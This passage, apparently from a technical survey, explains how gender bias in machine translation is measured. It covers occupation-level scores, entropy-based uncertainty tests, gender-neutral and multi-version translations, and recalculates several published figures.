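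| System | Mechanics | Nurses | GRAPE, parity | GRAPE, workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split everywhere | 50% | 50% | 0 / 0 | −0.44 / +4.0 |
| Matches the workforce | 90% | 10% | +0.8 / −0.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 100% | 0% | +1.0 / −1.0 | +0.11 / −1.0 |
| Always contradicts the stereotype | 0% | 100% | −1.0 / +1.0 | −1.0 / +9.0 |

All four systems use masculine forms in half of their translations, and half of all the workers are men, so their pooled GRAPE is 0 against both references. Their scores by occupation, however, differ. A tester who chooses the workforce as the reference accepts that, by these scores, the rigidly stereotyped system is closer to the standard than the system with an even split.

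Google Translate's score of +0.09 for feminine-stereotyped occupations in French may be a real example of this effect. The score looks almost balanced, but only 6 of the system's 436 occupations had a balanced split. The average probably combines occupations that the system nearly always translated as feminine, such as midwives, with others that it nearly always translated as masculine.

Pooling related occupations is sometimes unavoidable because 22 texts are too few for a precise estimate. If a system uses masculine forms in 11 of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. GRAPE magnifies this uncertainty when the reference share is small. With 22 texts about housekeepers and a reference of 3.5% men, one more masculine translation raises the masculine score by 1.3. A table by occupation is therefore easier to interpret if it gives the number of texts, the system's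 share and the reference share next to each score.

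## Measuring whether a system is uncertain when it should be

The counts in the last two sections come from one translation of each sentence. When a system translates "the mechanic" as "el mecánico", a count can't show whether "la mecánica" was nearly as probable or very unlikely. Translation systems calculate a probability for every possible next word, so a tester with access to those probabilities can measure how certain the system was.

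In March 2026, Staliūnaitė and colleagues proposed using this certainty to test for gender bias. They set two conditions for an unbiased system:

1. When the source states a person's gender, a translation with that gender should be more probable than one with the wrong gender.
2. When the source leaves the gender open, the system should be less certain than when the source states it.

Gender accuracy already covers much of the first condition. The second is that a system should be less certain about gender when the sentence is ambiguous. Testing this needs no labour statistics, because it compares a system only with itself. Early tests suggested that systems are often less certain when the sentence does indicate gender. For example, the probabilities of the Spanish articles "el" and "la" tended to be more even for a protester referred to as "she" than for one referred to as "they".

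### Entropy from 128 translations

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. To estimate it, Staliūnaitė and colleagues had each system translate every sentence 128 times, choosing each word at random according to its probability. If p is the share of feminine forms among the 128 translations and the rest are masculine, the entropy in bits is:

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

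| Feminine forms out of 128 | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1 bit |
| 43 | about 0.92 bits |
| 13 | about 0.47 bits |
| 1 | about 0.07 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits |

Entropy is the average surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, so rarer outcomes have higher surprisal. When 43 of the 128 translations are feminine, each feminine translation has a surprisal of 1.57 bits and each masculine one 0.59 bits, giving an entropy of 0.92 bits.

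Entropy can't show which gender a system favours, because the formula treats the two genders alike. A system that produces 128 feminine forms has an entropy of 0, and so does one that produces 128 masculine forms.

### Three ways to compare the translations

Gender entropy, described in the table above, sorts the translations only by the gender of the noun. A grammatical analysis program identifies that gender, as in WinoMT's own scoring.

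Semantic entropy groups a system's translations of a sentence by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find answers that a language model makes up. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A translation with "el mecánico" does not imply one with "la mecánica", so the two should fall into different groups. But the program that checks this may also separate translations for reasons unrelated to gender. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, it separated answers that gave only a year from answers that gave the full date.

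Similarity-sensitive entropy has no groups. It comes from ecology, where researchers use it to measure biodiversity while allowing for the fact that some species resemble each other. Cheng and Vlachos (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, adapted it to translation. A program rates the similarity of two translations from 0 to 1, and the surprisal of a translation is:

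surprisal = −log (average similarity to the sampled translations)

Suppose half of the translations use "el mecánico" and half use "la mecánica", but they are otherwise identical, and the program rates the two versions as 0.9 similar. The average similarity is then 0.95, and the entropy is only 0.07 bits, although the system is completely uncertain about gender. Cheng and Vlachos correct for this by raising each similarity to a power. With a power of 20, 0.9 becomes 0.12 and the entropy rises to 0.83 bits. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose the power that made the results agree most closely with gender entropy.

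They then turned their two conditions into two scores:

relative surprisal = (surprisal of the correct translation − surprisal of the incorrect one) ÷ mean of the two

relative entropy = (entropy on unambiguous sentences − entropy on ambiguous ones) ÷ mean of the two

An unbiased system should have negative values for both. Relative entropy can range from −2 to +2. In information theory, the term usually refers to a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions.

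### The experiment and its validation

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested OPUS-MT and a version of it altered to reduce bias, as well as M2M-100 and TowerPlus (TOWER+ in their paper). They used WinoMT for translation from English into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. For Spanish, German, Italian and Greek, they used mGeNTE, a set of 1,500 sentences, half of which leave gender open.

Comparing surprisal requires a correct and an incorrect translation, but WinoMT has no translations. Professional translators therefore translated 100 of its sentences into each of the four languages twice, once with a masculine noun and once with a feminine one, and marked which version fitted the source. For "The farmer bought a book from the writer and paid her", the French "l'auteure" is correct and "l'auteur" is incorrect. The translators' judgments agreed almost perfectly with WinoMT's labels.

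To validate the method, the researchers compared relative surprisal with gender accuracy on WinoMT's unambiguous sentences. Across the 16 combinations of system and language, the rank correlation was −0.84 for the similarity-sensitive version, so more accurate systems tended to favour the correct translation more strongly. The correlation was −0.42 for semantic entropy, +0.29 for gender entropy and 0 for a plain comparison of probabilities, and none of these three differs reliably from zero.

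Gender entropy failed this test even though it was designed specifically for gender. Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain that similarity-sensitive entropy also responds to gender in words other than the noun. When OPUS-MT translated "the courier thanked" into Russian, the noun was always masculine, but the verb was sometimes masculine and sometimes feminine. Gender entropy was 0 because the noun never changed, while similarity-sensitive entropy was 0.65.

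The correlation of −0.84 is good evidence for the first condition, with some reservations. All four systems were more accurate in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian, so differences between languages may account for much of the correlation. Some of the printed relative surprisals also don't match the average surprisals in the same paper, but recalculating all 16 from those averages gives a similar correlation, about −0.87. Most importantly, the test used only unambiguous sentences, so it doesn't show that relative entropy measures gender bias on ambiguous ones.

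On mGeNTE, the correlation was −0.40, which isn't reliably different from zero with 16 combinations. The researchers give two reasons. The "incorrect" translations in mGeNTE avoid gender instead of stating the wrong one, so a system is less likely to assign them a low probability. The sentences also don't contrast stereotypes with the stated gender, which leaves less bias to detect.

### Results on ambiguous sentences

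The table shows gender accuracy on unambiguous WinoMT sentences, then relative entropy under the similarity-sensitive measure, recalculated from the published entropies.

| System | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 68.0% / +0.09 | 64.3% / +0.22 | 45.3% / −0.10 | 48.6% / −0.07 |
| OPUS-MT, debiased | 68.1% / +0.09 | 64.8% / +0.11 | 46.1% / −0.08 | 48.4% / +0.08 |
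| M2M-100 | 70.8% / +0.21 | 61.7% / +0.15 | 47.8% / −0.11 | 48.5% / −0.22 |
| TowerPlus | 86.9% / −0.09 | 75.8% / −0.24 | 57.6% / −0.16 | 51.4% / −0.14 |

The scores had to be recalculated because the published figures for TowerPlus are plain differences between the two entropies. In French, its entropy was 2.72 on unambiguous sentences and 3.46 on ambiguous ones. The published score is the difference, −0.74, but the formula divides this by the mean of the two entropies, 3.09, to give −0.24. The published scores for Spanish, Ukrainian and Russian are −0.15, −0.73 and −0.48, while the formula gives −0.09, −0.16 and −0.14. The discrepancies are smaller for the other three systems because their published scores match the difference divided by the unambiguous entropy alone.

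All the signs stay the same, so TowerPlus still meets the second condition in all four languages. The ranking within a language changes only in Russian, where M2M-100 now has the most favourable score instead of TowerPlus. The correction also weakens the second explanation for the mGeNTE result. Staliūnaitė and colleagues supported it by noting that relative entropy reached a magnitude of 0.74 on WinoMT but only 0.25 on mGeNTE. With the same formula for both, the largest magnitudes are 0.24 on WinoMT and 0.26 on mGeNTE.

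TowerPlus had the most favourable relative entropy on mGeNTE too, with values from −0.04 in Greek to −0.26 in German. Most of the other systems' scores were close to zero. TowerPlus's Spanish and Italian entropies are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

The paper's main conclusion is that bias on ambiguous sentences does not follow directly from translation quality or from bias on unambiguous sentences. The WinoMT results support this. In Spanish, M2M-100 was more accurate than OPUS-MT but had worse relative entropy. Across all 16 combinations in the table, the rank correlation between gender accuracy and relative entropy is about +0.26, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few combinations. The correlation would be strongly negative if accurate systems were reliably better on ambiguous sentences.

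Translation quality is no better a guide. OPUS-MT scored 84.9 in Spanish and 70.8 in Ukrainian on COMET, a program that grades translations, but it met the second condition in Ukrainian and not in Spanish. In Greek, TowerPlus had the lowest score of the four systems, 66.2 compared with about 78 for the others, but the best relative entropy.

By contrast, within each system that met the second condition, the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences was usually largest among the sentences it translated best.

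Staliūnaitė and colleagues also compared each sentence's entropy with the average for its "he", "she" and "they" versions. Feminine pronouns generally raised the entropy and masculine ones lowered it. This fits Manna and colleagues' account, in which a feminine form is a correction to a masculine default. If the correction only partly succeeds, the translations will include both genders.

### Uncertainty about gender or about wording

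The mechanic sentence from the first section shows what affects these scores. The table gives the number of feminine nouns in OPUS-MT's 128 translations, followed by the similarity-sensitive entropy.

| Pronoun in the source | Spanish | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0 / 0.75 | 0 / 2.41 | 0 / 0.33 |
| she | 43 / 1.64 | 72 / 2.75 | 0 / 0.00 |
| they | 0 / 0.74 | 0 / 2.38 | 0 / 0.37 |

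In Spanish, OPUS-MT varied the mechanic's gender only when the source used "she", which made the gender clear. When the source used "they", either gender would have been acceptable, but the system produced "el mecánico" every time. This is the opposite of what the second condition requires. Gender entropy is 0 for "he", 0.92 for "she" and 0 for "they", which gives a relative entropy of +2, the worst possible value.

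In Ukrainian, the "they" sentence has an entropy of 2.38 even though all 128 translations made the mechanic a man. Nearly all of that variety must come from differences in wording other than the mechanic's gender. A good translation system can vary its wording, since most sentences have many correct translations, as Cheng and Vlachos point out. Subtracting one entropy from the other removes this variety only if the two kinds of sentence have equal amounts of it. The word "they" may add some, because a translator can read it as singular or plural.

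Gender entropy excludes this variety, and its results are much less favourable. The paper reports gender entropy for three of the systems. Each cell below shows the average for unambiguous sentences, then for ambiguous ones.

| Target language | OPUS-MT | OPUS-MT, debiased | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| French | 0.23 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.17 |
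| Ukrainian | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Russian | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.06 | 0.15 / 0.10 |

In all 12 cases, the noun's gender varied less when the source left it open. Semantic entropy was also lower for those sources in 11 of the 12. Five of these cases, all in Ukrainian or Russian, had met the second condition under the similarity-sensitive measure. Those favourable scores therefore probably reflect variation in wording more than in the noun's gender, although gender entropy misses gender in verbs.

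Choosing a suitable similarity measure could reduce the problem. Cheng and Vlachos describe similarity-sensitive entropy as a family of measures, one for each way of judging similarity, and argue that the choice should suit the purpose. To predict whether a system would translate names correctly, they got the best results by comparing only the names. By the same reasoning, a test of gender bias should compare only the words that express the person's gender, including verbs and adjectives.

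For TowerPlus, the paper reports only the similarity-sensitive figures. Its relative entropy is favourable in Spanish and French, where Manna and colleagues found masculine forms in over 90% of its translations of sentences with "they". The two results are compatible if most of TowerPlus's extra uncertainty is about wording, or if sampling produces feminine forms that its ordinary output does not contain. Publishing its gender entropy would help decide between these explanations.

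### The effect of debiasing

A translation system represents each word as a long list of numbers. Hard debiasing uses the difference between the lists for masculine and feminine words, such as "he" and "she", to identify a gender component, then removes it from the lists for words that should be neutral, such as "mechanic". Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied this technique to OPUS-MT, in the part of the network that processes the English, and only to occupations that the system stores as a single unit.

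Gender accuracy hardly changed in any language. In Russian, it fell from 48.57% to 48.42%, but relative entropy rose from −0.07 to +0.08 (the paper prints −0.08 and +0.08), so the debiased system no longer met the second condition. A test with only unambiguous sentences would have shown almost no effect.

It is less clear that the system became more biased. Debiasing reduced the overall variety of the Russian translations, from 1.56 to 1.05 on unambiguous sentences and from 1.68 to 0.97 on ambiguous ones. The score changed sign because the reduction was larger on the ambiguous sentences. Gender entropy, measured on the same sentences, rose from 0.03 to 0.06 on the ambiguous ones and stayed at 0.12 on the unambiguous ones. By that measure, debiasing slightly improved the system.

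The French result has a similar problem. After debiasing, the system was more certain on ambiguous sentences, with entropy down from 1.43 to 1.08. Relative entropy improved from +0.22 to +0.11 only because entropy on unambiguous sentences fell further, from 1.79 to 1.21. The researchers count this improvement as the expected benefit of debiasing.

In Ukrainian, debiasing reduced the number of masculine nouns by 8.41%, compared with 0.88 to 2.49% in the other languages. In sentences about a mechanic, it replaced one default gender with another. Feminine translations rose from 72 to all 128 when the pronoun was "she", as they should, but also from none to all 128 when it was "they", which leaves the gender unstated.

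Staliūnaitė and colleagues present this as a case that their measure detects, because the entropy of the "they" sentence fell from 2.38 to 2.03. But the entropies of the "he" and "she" versions fell more, to 1.57 and 2.05, so the relative entropy of the mechanic sentence went from +0.08 to −0.11, which counts as an improvement. Counting the masculine and feminine forms reveals the change.

### Sampled translations and ordinary output

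Most translation systems use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step and outputs the best complete one, so users rarely see randomly sampled translations. If a system gives "el mecánico" a probability of 60% and "la mecánica" 40%, its gender entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum. But if the system always outputs the more probable version, users will see "el mecánico" every time.

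*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in German-to-English translation. The system using random sampling reproduced 35% of the occurrences of "she" in the human translations, while the one using beam search reproduced only 4% but did better on masculine pronouns. The researchers had given the beam search system much less training to make overall translation quality equal. When they used fully trained systems for both methods, beam search still shifted the output towards the pronouns more common in the training data, which in English were masculine.

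A system can therefore meet the second condition and still give every user a masculine translation. Entropy describes what the system has learned, so finding out what users receive requires counting the genders in its ordinary output.

Sampling can also hide uncertainty. To avoid nonsensical translations, Staliūnaitė and colleagues excluded words below a minimum probability, which the paper gives as 0.2. With that threshold, "la" would never appear in the sample if its probability were 0.15, and gender entropy would be 0. Cheng and Vlachos used a threshold of 0.02 for the same kind of sampling, so 0.2 may be a misprint. If 0.2 is correct, the tests treated moderately uncertain systems as completely certain.

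### Is equal uncertainty the right ideal?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe the ideal system as one that gives masculine and feminine forms equal probability when the source leaves gender open. This applies the previous section's parity standard to probabilities and is open to the same objection. A system whose probabilities matched a workforce that is 90% men would have a gender entropy of only 0.47 bits, about half the maximum.

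The second condition is much weaker than this ideal, because it requires only that a system be more uncertain on ambiguous sentences than on unambiguous ones. Suppose that a system always translates a stated gender correctly, and that for an ambiguous "they" it produces 127 masculine translations and one feminine one. Its gender entropy is 0 on the unambiguous sentences and 0.07 on the ambiguous sentence. Its relative entropy is then −2, the best possible score, even though it almost always defaults to the masculine. A system that follows gender cues more reliably needs less uncertainty on ambiguous sentences to score well. Reporting the two entropies separately would avoid this problem.

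Gender entropy also doesn't measure whether a system avoids specifying a gender. A system that always found a natural gender-neutral wording would have an entropy of 0, the same as one that always used the masculine.

Even if a system gave both genders equal probability, it would still have to decide what to output. If it picked a gender at random, the same doctor could be a man in one paragraph and a woman in the next. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, an earlier version of the study, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) wrote that in such cases a well-designed model should ask the user for clarification or offer several alternatives instead of settling on one translation. On that view, uncertainty is useful mainly as a signal that the source is ambiguous, and a system could act on that signal even if it gave one gender a higher probability.

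## Translations that keep the gender open or offer both forms

A system that detects that the source sentence leaves gender open must still produce a translation. In Spanish, for example, "I am tired" is "estoy cansada" if the speaker is a woman and "estoy cansado" if the speaker is a man. A system can handle this choice in four defensible ways, and each needs its own measurement.

| What the system does | Output for "I am tired" | What a tester has to measure |
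|---|---|---|
| Chooses each gender equally often | "Estoy cansada" one time, "Estoy cansado" another | The split over many sentences, compared with a reference distribution |
| Avoids gender | "Siento cansancio" (I feel tiredness) | How often the wording is neutral when the gender is open, and correctly gendered when the source states it |
| Gives both versions | "Estoy cansada" and "Estoy cansado" | Whether the set is complete, and whether it appears only when needed |
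| Asks the user | "Feminine or masculine?", then the matching version | How often it asks when the gender is open, and how often it asks needlessly |

A measure made for one of these can be useless for another. GRAPE, for example, leaves out neutral translations. A system that translates 90 of 100 sentences neutrally and the other 10 as masculine gets the same GRAPE score as one that translates all 100 as masculine.

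It is easy to measure whether a system chooses masculine and feminine forms equally often, but hard to justify its choice in a single ambiguous sentence. Suppose 50 women and 50 men each write "I am tired". A system that always uses the masculine misgenders all 50 women. One that chooses at random misgenders about 25 women and 25 men, so it makes about as many mistakes but distributes them more evenly.

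### Neutral wording, but only when the gender is open

Languages with grammatical gender can still refer to people without specifying their gender. In the Italian part of mGeNTE, the test set from the previous section, the usual translation of "pensioners" is the masculine "i pensionati". Translators replaced it with "le persone pensionate" (people with pensions) or "chi percepisce una pensione" (those who receive a pension). "Persona" is grammatically feminine, but it can refer to anyone.

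When the source states a gender, leaving it out can make the translation worse. In one mGeNTE sentence, the speaker says that "we women" suffer most in war zones. A neutral Italian translation uses "people like me" and a German one uses only "we", so both lose the point about women. Two Spanish translators wrote "las personas de género femenino" (people of the feminine gender), which is clumsy and still states the gender.

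Researchers therefore require a translation to be neutral when the source leaves gender open and gendered when the source states it. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, a system that always translates neutrally scores 50%, and so does one that follows every gender cue but never translates neutrally. The overall score can't distinguish these two systems, so testers need a separate score for each kind of sentence.

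mGeNTE's 1,500 sentences per language, half of them with open gender, come from European Parliament debates. Scoring neutral translations is difficult because there are so many good ones. When three translators neutralised the same 200 sentences, they produced identical wording in only 9 to 15% of cases, depending on the language. Comparing a system's output with one model answer would therefore reject many acceptable translations.

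*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* instead used GPT-4o to judge whether translations were gender-neutral. The model listed every phrase that referred to a person and labelled each one masculine, feminine or neutral. A translation counted as neutral only if all of these phrases were neutral. On the 1,000 translations that people also labelled, GPT-4o was right about 92% of the time.

The researchers tested five open language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was given four worked examples and labelled the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" before translating it. The models labelled sentences well, with average F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.94, and handled stated genders consistently. They produced neutral translations much less reliably, especially in Italian and Greek. After labelling a sentence "neutral", a model often used a gendered form anyway, in some languages more than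 half the time.

Recognising that a gender is open and finding neutral wording seem to be separate skills. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the five models, the label "neutral" had about the same influence on the translation whether the result was neutral or gendered. The neutral examples and the guidelines on neutral wording helped more than the label.

The results also depended on the instructions. All the models did worst when the prompt left out the guidelines and the opening line describing them as specialists in neutral translation, and Llama 3.3 70B fell to the level of the small models. Someone who simply asks for a translation will probably get fewer neutral translations than the best scores suggest.

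Even professional translators sometimes make a translation less accurate to keep it gender-neutral. One Spanish version of "Pensioners are in favour" is "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). The English is about pensioners in general, but the Spanish is only about some of them.

### A test where neutral wording is easy

Parliamentary sentences may be too hard a test, because one sentence can need several neutral phrases. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) covers only adjectives, most of which have a neutral synonym. It uses translations by 21 systems into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic.

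The English sentences are short pieces of dialogue. In "You're stubborn", followed by "I said to him", the stubborn person is a man. With "I'm stubborn" in its place, that person's gender is open. A dictionary lookup then shows whether the translated adjective is masculine, feminine or neutral. Dawkins and colleagues found five ways of avoiding a choice:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| An adjective with the same form for both genders | Spanish "fuerte" (strong) for "fit" |
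| The neuter form, if the language has one | Czech "nesmyslné" for "nonsensical" |
| A different part of speech | Spanish "en forma" (in shape) for "fit" |
| The English word | "fit" |
| A double form | Spanish "musculoso/a" for "fit" |

Their main score is the difference between two shares:

neutral response = neutral share when the gender is open − neutral share when the source states it

This score combines both requirements. A system that is always neutral scores 100 − 100 = 0, and one that is never neutral scores 0 − 0 = 0. A system scores high only if it is neutral when the source leaves the gender open and gendered when the source states it. The practical maximum is below 100 because some adjectives have the same form for men and women. In Spanish, 39% of translations were neutral even when the source stated the gender, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic. Calling a man "fuerte"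 (strong) is not a mistake, so a low neutral response can come partly from such adjectives.

When "I" or "you" left the gender open, no system's share of neutral translations changed by more than 3 points in any language. Most systems used more masculine forms. Singular "they" had slightly more effect, but only five of the 21 systems responded to it, each in one language and none in Spanish.

The largest response came from Claude 3.5 in Icelandic, where the neutral share rose from 22% to 40%. Double forms account for all of that increase, rising by 21.5 points while the other four strategies together fell by about 3.5. Dawkins and colleagues count double forms as an attempt at neutrality, but nearly all of them offer only a masculine and a feminine, so under a stricter definition Claude 3.5 became slightly less neutral. The other four responses were 7 to 8 points, or only 13 or 14 of the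 176 translations with "they".

Another part of the study suggests why systems so rarely switch to a neutral synonym. The researchers added gender-stereotyped adverbs, such as "gently" or "brusquely", to sentences in which someone describes themselves. With feminine-stereotyped adverbs, the share of feminine forms in one commercial system's Spanish translations rose from 16% to 36%, but the share of neutral forms stayed at 36%. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that systems choose the adjective first and its gender afterwards, when it is too late to switch to a neutral adjective such as "fuerte".

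### How many versions make a complete set

Giving both versions avoids awkward wording, but the number of versions grows quickly. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish translations:

- El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe.
- El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa.
- La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe.
- La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa.

Each additional person of unspecified gender doubles the number of versions, so three people require eight and n people require 2ⁿ. Many earlier systems offered only an all-masculine and an all-feminine version, which covers half of the possibilities for two people and a quarter for three. If neutral wording is a third option, two people require nine versions. *GATE X-E* (2024), a test set for translation into English, covers all three options for up to two people, although English sometimes has no commonly used neutral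 term.

Garg and colleagues avoid writing out every version by producing one sentence with slots:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

Three slots allow eight combinations, but four of them are ungrammatical, such as "El secretario estaba enojada". The system therefore also has to link each slot to a person. "Enojado" describes the secretary, so it must change when "secretario" does. The trained Spanish model linked 92.5% of its slots correctly.

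The researchers set three conditions for a correct set of translations. The versions must agree grammatically, and they must differ only in gender, since a change of tone or formality could introduce a new bias. The system should also offer alternatives only when the source leaves the gender open. For example, "She is a boss" should produce only "Ella es una jefa".

### Two kinds of precision and recall

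Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *GATE*, had linguists compile about 2,000 English sentences each for Spanish, French and Italian, with a translation for every combination of genders. The test is for "rewriters", programs that take a finished translation and produce the version with the other gender. For sentences with one person of open gender, the scores are:

precision = correct rewrites ÷ rewrites attempted

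recall = correct rewrites ÷ all test sentences

A rewrite is correct only if the whole sentence matches the linguists' version. Partial credit would make little sense, because changing only some of the words usually breaks the grammar or alters the meaning. In March 2023, Google Translate gave two Spanish versions of "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer", but it changed only the lawyer's gender and made the nurse a woman in both.

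Rarrick and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tested their own rewriter. It turned masculine Spanish sentences into feminine ones with a precision of 95% and a recall of 40%. The second versions it produced were nearly always right, but it produced none for more than half of the sentences, partly because it skipped any sentence longer than 20 words. In a separate check on 200 machine-translated sentences, its recall was 41%, compared with 14% for a public online translator. Both had a precision above 95%.

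Every sentence in GATE calls for alternatives, so a system that also offered them for "She is a boss" would lose nothing. Garg and colleagues filled this gap by adding sentences from MT-GenEval, many of which state the gender of everyone in them. They also defined the scores differently:

precision = sentences where alternatives are both needed and offered ÷ sentences where the system offers them

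recall = sentences where alternatives are both needed and offered ÷ sentences where they are needed

Their trained model reached 94.3% precision and 92.0% recall in Spanish, and 80.7% and 77.2% in Russian. These figures measure whether the model offered alternatives when it should, but not whether the alternatives were correct. Another pair of scores, which compares the content of the slots with the reference, was only 62.4% and 66.4% for the Spanish model. Some of the mismatches are probably good translations that use different words. The same scores were 88.1% and 93.0% when a slower version of the method started from the reference translation.

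The 95% from GATE and the 94.3% from Garg and colleagues therefore measure different things. For a fair comparison, Garg and colleagues also ran the slower version on GATE's exact-match test. From masculine to feminine Spanish, it had a precision of 89.6% and a recall of 69.2%, about 5 points lower in precision than GATE and 29 points higher in recall.

Offering alternatives need not make translations worse overall. On an ordinary translation test scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, the Spanish model scored the same as one without the feature. The largest loss was 0.7 points, in Russian.

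### Occupations, adjectives and "their"

*GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) tests how systems translate sentences that leave gender open, first without a request for alternatives and then with one. Its 510 English sentences include 30 simple ones, such as "The assistant finished the work". Ten of the occupations are mostly female in US statistics, ten are mostly male and ten are mixed. Another 450 sentences come from adding each of 15 adjectives in turn to the simple ones, and the last 30 have "their work" in place of "the work".

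In early 2025, the researchers had DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the small model EuroLLM translate the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch, and labelled the results by hand. Excluding the sentences with "their", an average of 73.5% of the Spanish translations were masculine, 72.3% of the Greek and 67.3% of the German. Neutral translations were rare or absent in these three languages. In Dutch they made up 60 to 75%, largely because most Dutch job titles have no separate feminine form.

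Adjectives mattered less than occupations. In Greek, German and Spanish, the systems used masculine forms for 87 to 93% of the people in mostly male and mixed occupations, whatever the adjective. Adjectives made a difference only in mostly female occupations, where "pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely. "Stable" did too, but only because the systems repeatedly mistranslated it as the noun for a building where horses are kept.

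"Their" did not make the translations more neutral. None of the four systems produced a neutral Spanish translation of these sentences. Some made the person plural, turning one firefighter into "los bomberos". In Dutch, "their" made the translations less neutral, because a possessive added gender to sentences that would otherwise have had none. DeepL and Google Translate often wrote "zijn werk" (his work). Only 7% of DeepL's translations and none of Google's were neutral, compared with 70% of GPT-4o's.

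Hackenbuchner and colleagues count a masculine or feminine translation of "their" as incorrect, since the person may be non-binary. Researchers who build on WinoMT usually accept either gender after "they", so the same Spanish sentence can count as an error in one test and be acceptable in another.

Asking for alternatives had a much larger effect. The researchers told GPT-4o to translate the 30 basic sentences with "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender". In Spanish, 43% of the translations were masculine, 39% feminine and about 8% neutral or inclusive. In German, masculine and feminine translations were equally common, and 16% were neutral. But GPT-4o gave an average of 3.8 German versions per sentence, and sometimes eight, and some differed in wording unrelated to gender. Such sets of translations are not correct by the standard of Garg and colleagues. EuroLLM mostly failed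 to give usable alternatives.

### What commercial translators offer

Google has shown feminine and masculine versions of some translations since Johnson (2018) announced the feature in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*. According to Google's 2024 help page *Get gendered translations*, several languages had both versions for single words, but fewer had them for short phrases and sentences. In 2026, Google still warns users that the feature doesn't work with all of its translation options.

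Apple's Translate app lets the user choose a gender for each person separately. According to Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*, the feature uses a method that Garg and colleagues developed at the company. It works from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Apple lists neutral forms and non-binary identities among the problems still to solve.

Chatbots can offer feminine and neutral translations as well as masculine ones, but users have to know what to request. In 2025, Dawkins and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT gave masculine translations in response to a simple instruction. Both chatbots gave masculine and feminine versions when told to consider gender, and neutral ones only when reminded that gender is not binary.

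Of these products, Apple's menu comes closest to asking the user which gender is meant. This works if the user knows the person, as when someone translates an email about a colleague. But a reader of a foreign news story may not know the person's gender, and a company translating thousands of product reviews has nobody to make the choices. Dawkins and colleagues argue that language models should ultimately be judged on a single translation, because large-scale use requires one. For such use, neutral wording is the only one of the four options that avoids both guessing the gender and giving a second version.

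### Can the masculine stand for everyone?

Some people would reject all of these options because they think the masculine already serves as the neutral form. Rarrick and colleagues describe this traditional rule for Spanish, French and Italian, in which the masculine covers mixed groups and people of unknown gender, and only feminine forms specify gender. On this view, "los pensionistas" is a correct and complete translation of "pensioners", and "las personas pensionistas" only adds words.

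The half of mGeNTE that leaves gender open consists largely of plurals such as "citizens" and "colleagues", where the traditional rule is strongest. Someone who accepts that rule would not see masculine translations of them as failures. GATE's linguists wrote a feminine version even where the masculine could be generic, but in Italian they marked these sentences, 229 out of 2,269, so that testers could leave them out.

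In the reader research described in the first section, generic masculines made people think of men first, which counts against the idea that the masculine is neutral in effect. Such findings can't settle which form is grammatically correct, so defenders of the rule can accept them and still keep it. But a translation that follows the rule may still make readers picture men when the English did not.

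The rule also covers fewer cases than a masculine default does. A woman who writes "I am tired" knows her own gender and would write "estoy cansada" in Spanish, so "estoy cansado" is wrong for her even if one accepts generic masculines. Rarrick and colleagues looked separately at sentences whose speaker probably knows the person's gender, where the traditional rule least supports a masculine default. Their rewriter's recall was higher on these sentences, at 50% instead of 41%. The online translator's recall rose from 14% to 21%, which means it still offered a correct second version only about a fifth of the time.

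English also has generic masculines, which can make it unclear whether a sentence specifies gender. Garg and colleagues give the example "A judge must certify that he has familiarized himself with...", where "he" may mean any judge. They told their annotators not to take nouns such as "actor" and "sportsmen" alone as evidence of masculine gender, but gave no rule for a generic "he". Annotators will therefore require a masculine translation of "judge" if they read the pronoun as a gender cue, but both masculine and feminine translations if they read it as generic.

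## Errors in the measurements

To score a translation, a person or program must first decide which gender it expresses. Mistakes in that decision, unsuitable test texts and small samples affect the results for both ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. Uncertainty about what "they" means mainly affects sentences that are meant to leave gender open.

### Misreading the gender of a translation

Stanovsky and colleagues checked the two programs that find the translated occupation and read its gender in WinoMT by having two native speakers label 100 translations for each system and language. The programs agreed with the human labels 87% of the time on average, and more than 85% for every system and language. The speakers agreed with each other only 90% of the time because some translations were incoherent, so not all of the disagreement comes from errors by the programs.

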